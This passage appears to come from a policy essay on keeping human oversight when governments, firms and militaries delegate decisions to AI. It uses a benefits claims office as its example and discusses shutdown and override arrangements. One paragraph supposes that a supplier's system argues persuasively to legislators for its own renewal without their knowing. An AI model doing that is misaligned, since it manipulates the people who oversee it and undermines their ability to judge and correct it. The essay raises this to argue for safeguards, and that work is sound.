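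Knowledge of an issue also helps a little, since AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about it and 7.0 among those who knew less. This is another reason to keep caseworkers who decide claims themselves, since legislators can ask them whether the system's account is right.

The study's results may not fully apply to a parliament. Its participants had no vote on the policies they discussed, while legislators do, and legislators also have advisers, parties and constituents. The researchers also told the systems to persuade, whereas a well-behaved system would present both sides. But a supplier could tell its system to argue for renewal, or train it on material that favours the product, and legislators might not know.

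### Objections to holding back

A trading firm or an army that adopts these safeguards may lose to an opponent that acts without waiting for people. The claims office doesn't face this problem, because no rival agency can take its claimants away. The usual solution is a rule that binds all the rivals. A regulator can impose one on firms, but states would have to agree on one and check that the others obeyed. An inspector can count missiles but can't easily tell whether a person approved a target, so competition remains an objection to these safeguards for most military uses. The objection is weaker for the decision to launch nuclear weapons, where a false alarm could destroy both sides.

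Limiting delegation also means giving up real benefits. Suppose people make mistakes in 5% of claims and the system in only 2%. In the redesigned office, people decide 200,000 claims a year, so the office makes 6,000 more mistakes than if the system decided them all. Those extra mistakes do serious harm to the people affected, and their number grows as the system improves.

The office can recover much of it by showing caseworkers the system's answer only after they have recorded their own. If the caseworker and the system rarely make the same mistake, they will disagree in about 7% of these cases, or 14,000 a year. Reviewing these disagreements would take about nine more caseworkers. The reviewers would see every mistake that the caseworker and the system did not share, but would sometimes choose the wrong answer.

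Public law also does not reach most private delegation. The nondelegation doctrine binds Congress, but a company's board may let an AI set its budget as long as the directors meet their general duty to supervise the business. Engin and colleagues write that large platforms already govern much of public life while answering to shareholders. Governments can impose some safeguards through licences and their own contracts with suppliers. Caputo suggests that if access to computing power becomes essential to modern life, companies may need procedural rules for sharing it out, like those agencies follow for welfare. Such rules would be most justified where customers can't easily leave.

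The most fundamental objection is that people might be right to cede some decisions permanently. They already keep politicians from setting interest rates, and an AI might prove better than any committee at some comparable task. Engin and colleagues reply that a decision which prevents later generations from contesting it is not fully legitimate, because those generations never agreed to it. But every constitution binds people who never agreed to it, and this is tolerable because they can amend it.

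The reply is therefore an argument only against ceding a power irrevocably. An override can also be compatible with a commitment, as with the British Treasury's reserve power over the Bank of England. Even when an arrangement is meant to prevent any one party from interfering, the parties can keep the power to end it together. For example, two states might let an AI monitor a treaty because neither could overrule it alone, but agree that they can jointly switch it off.
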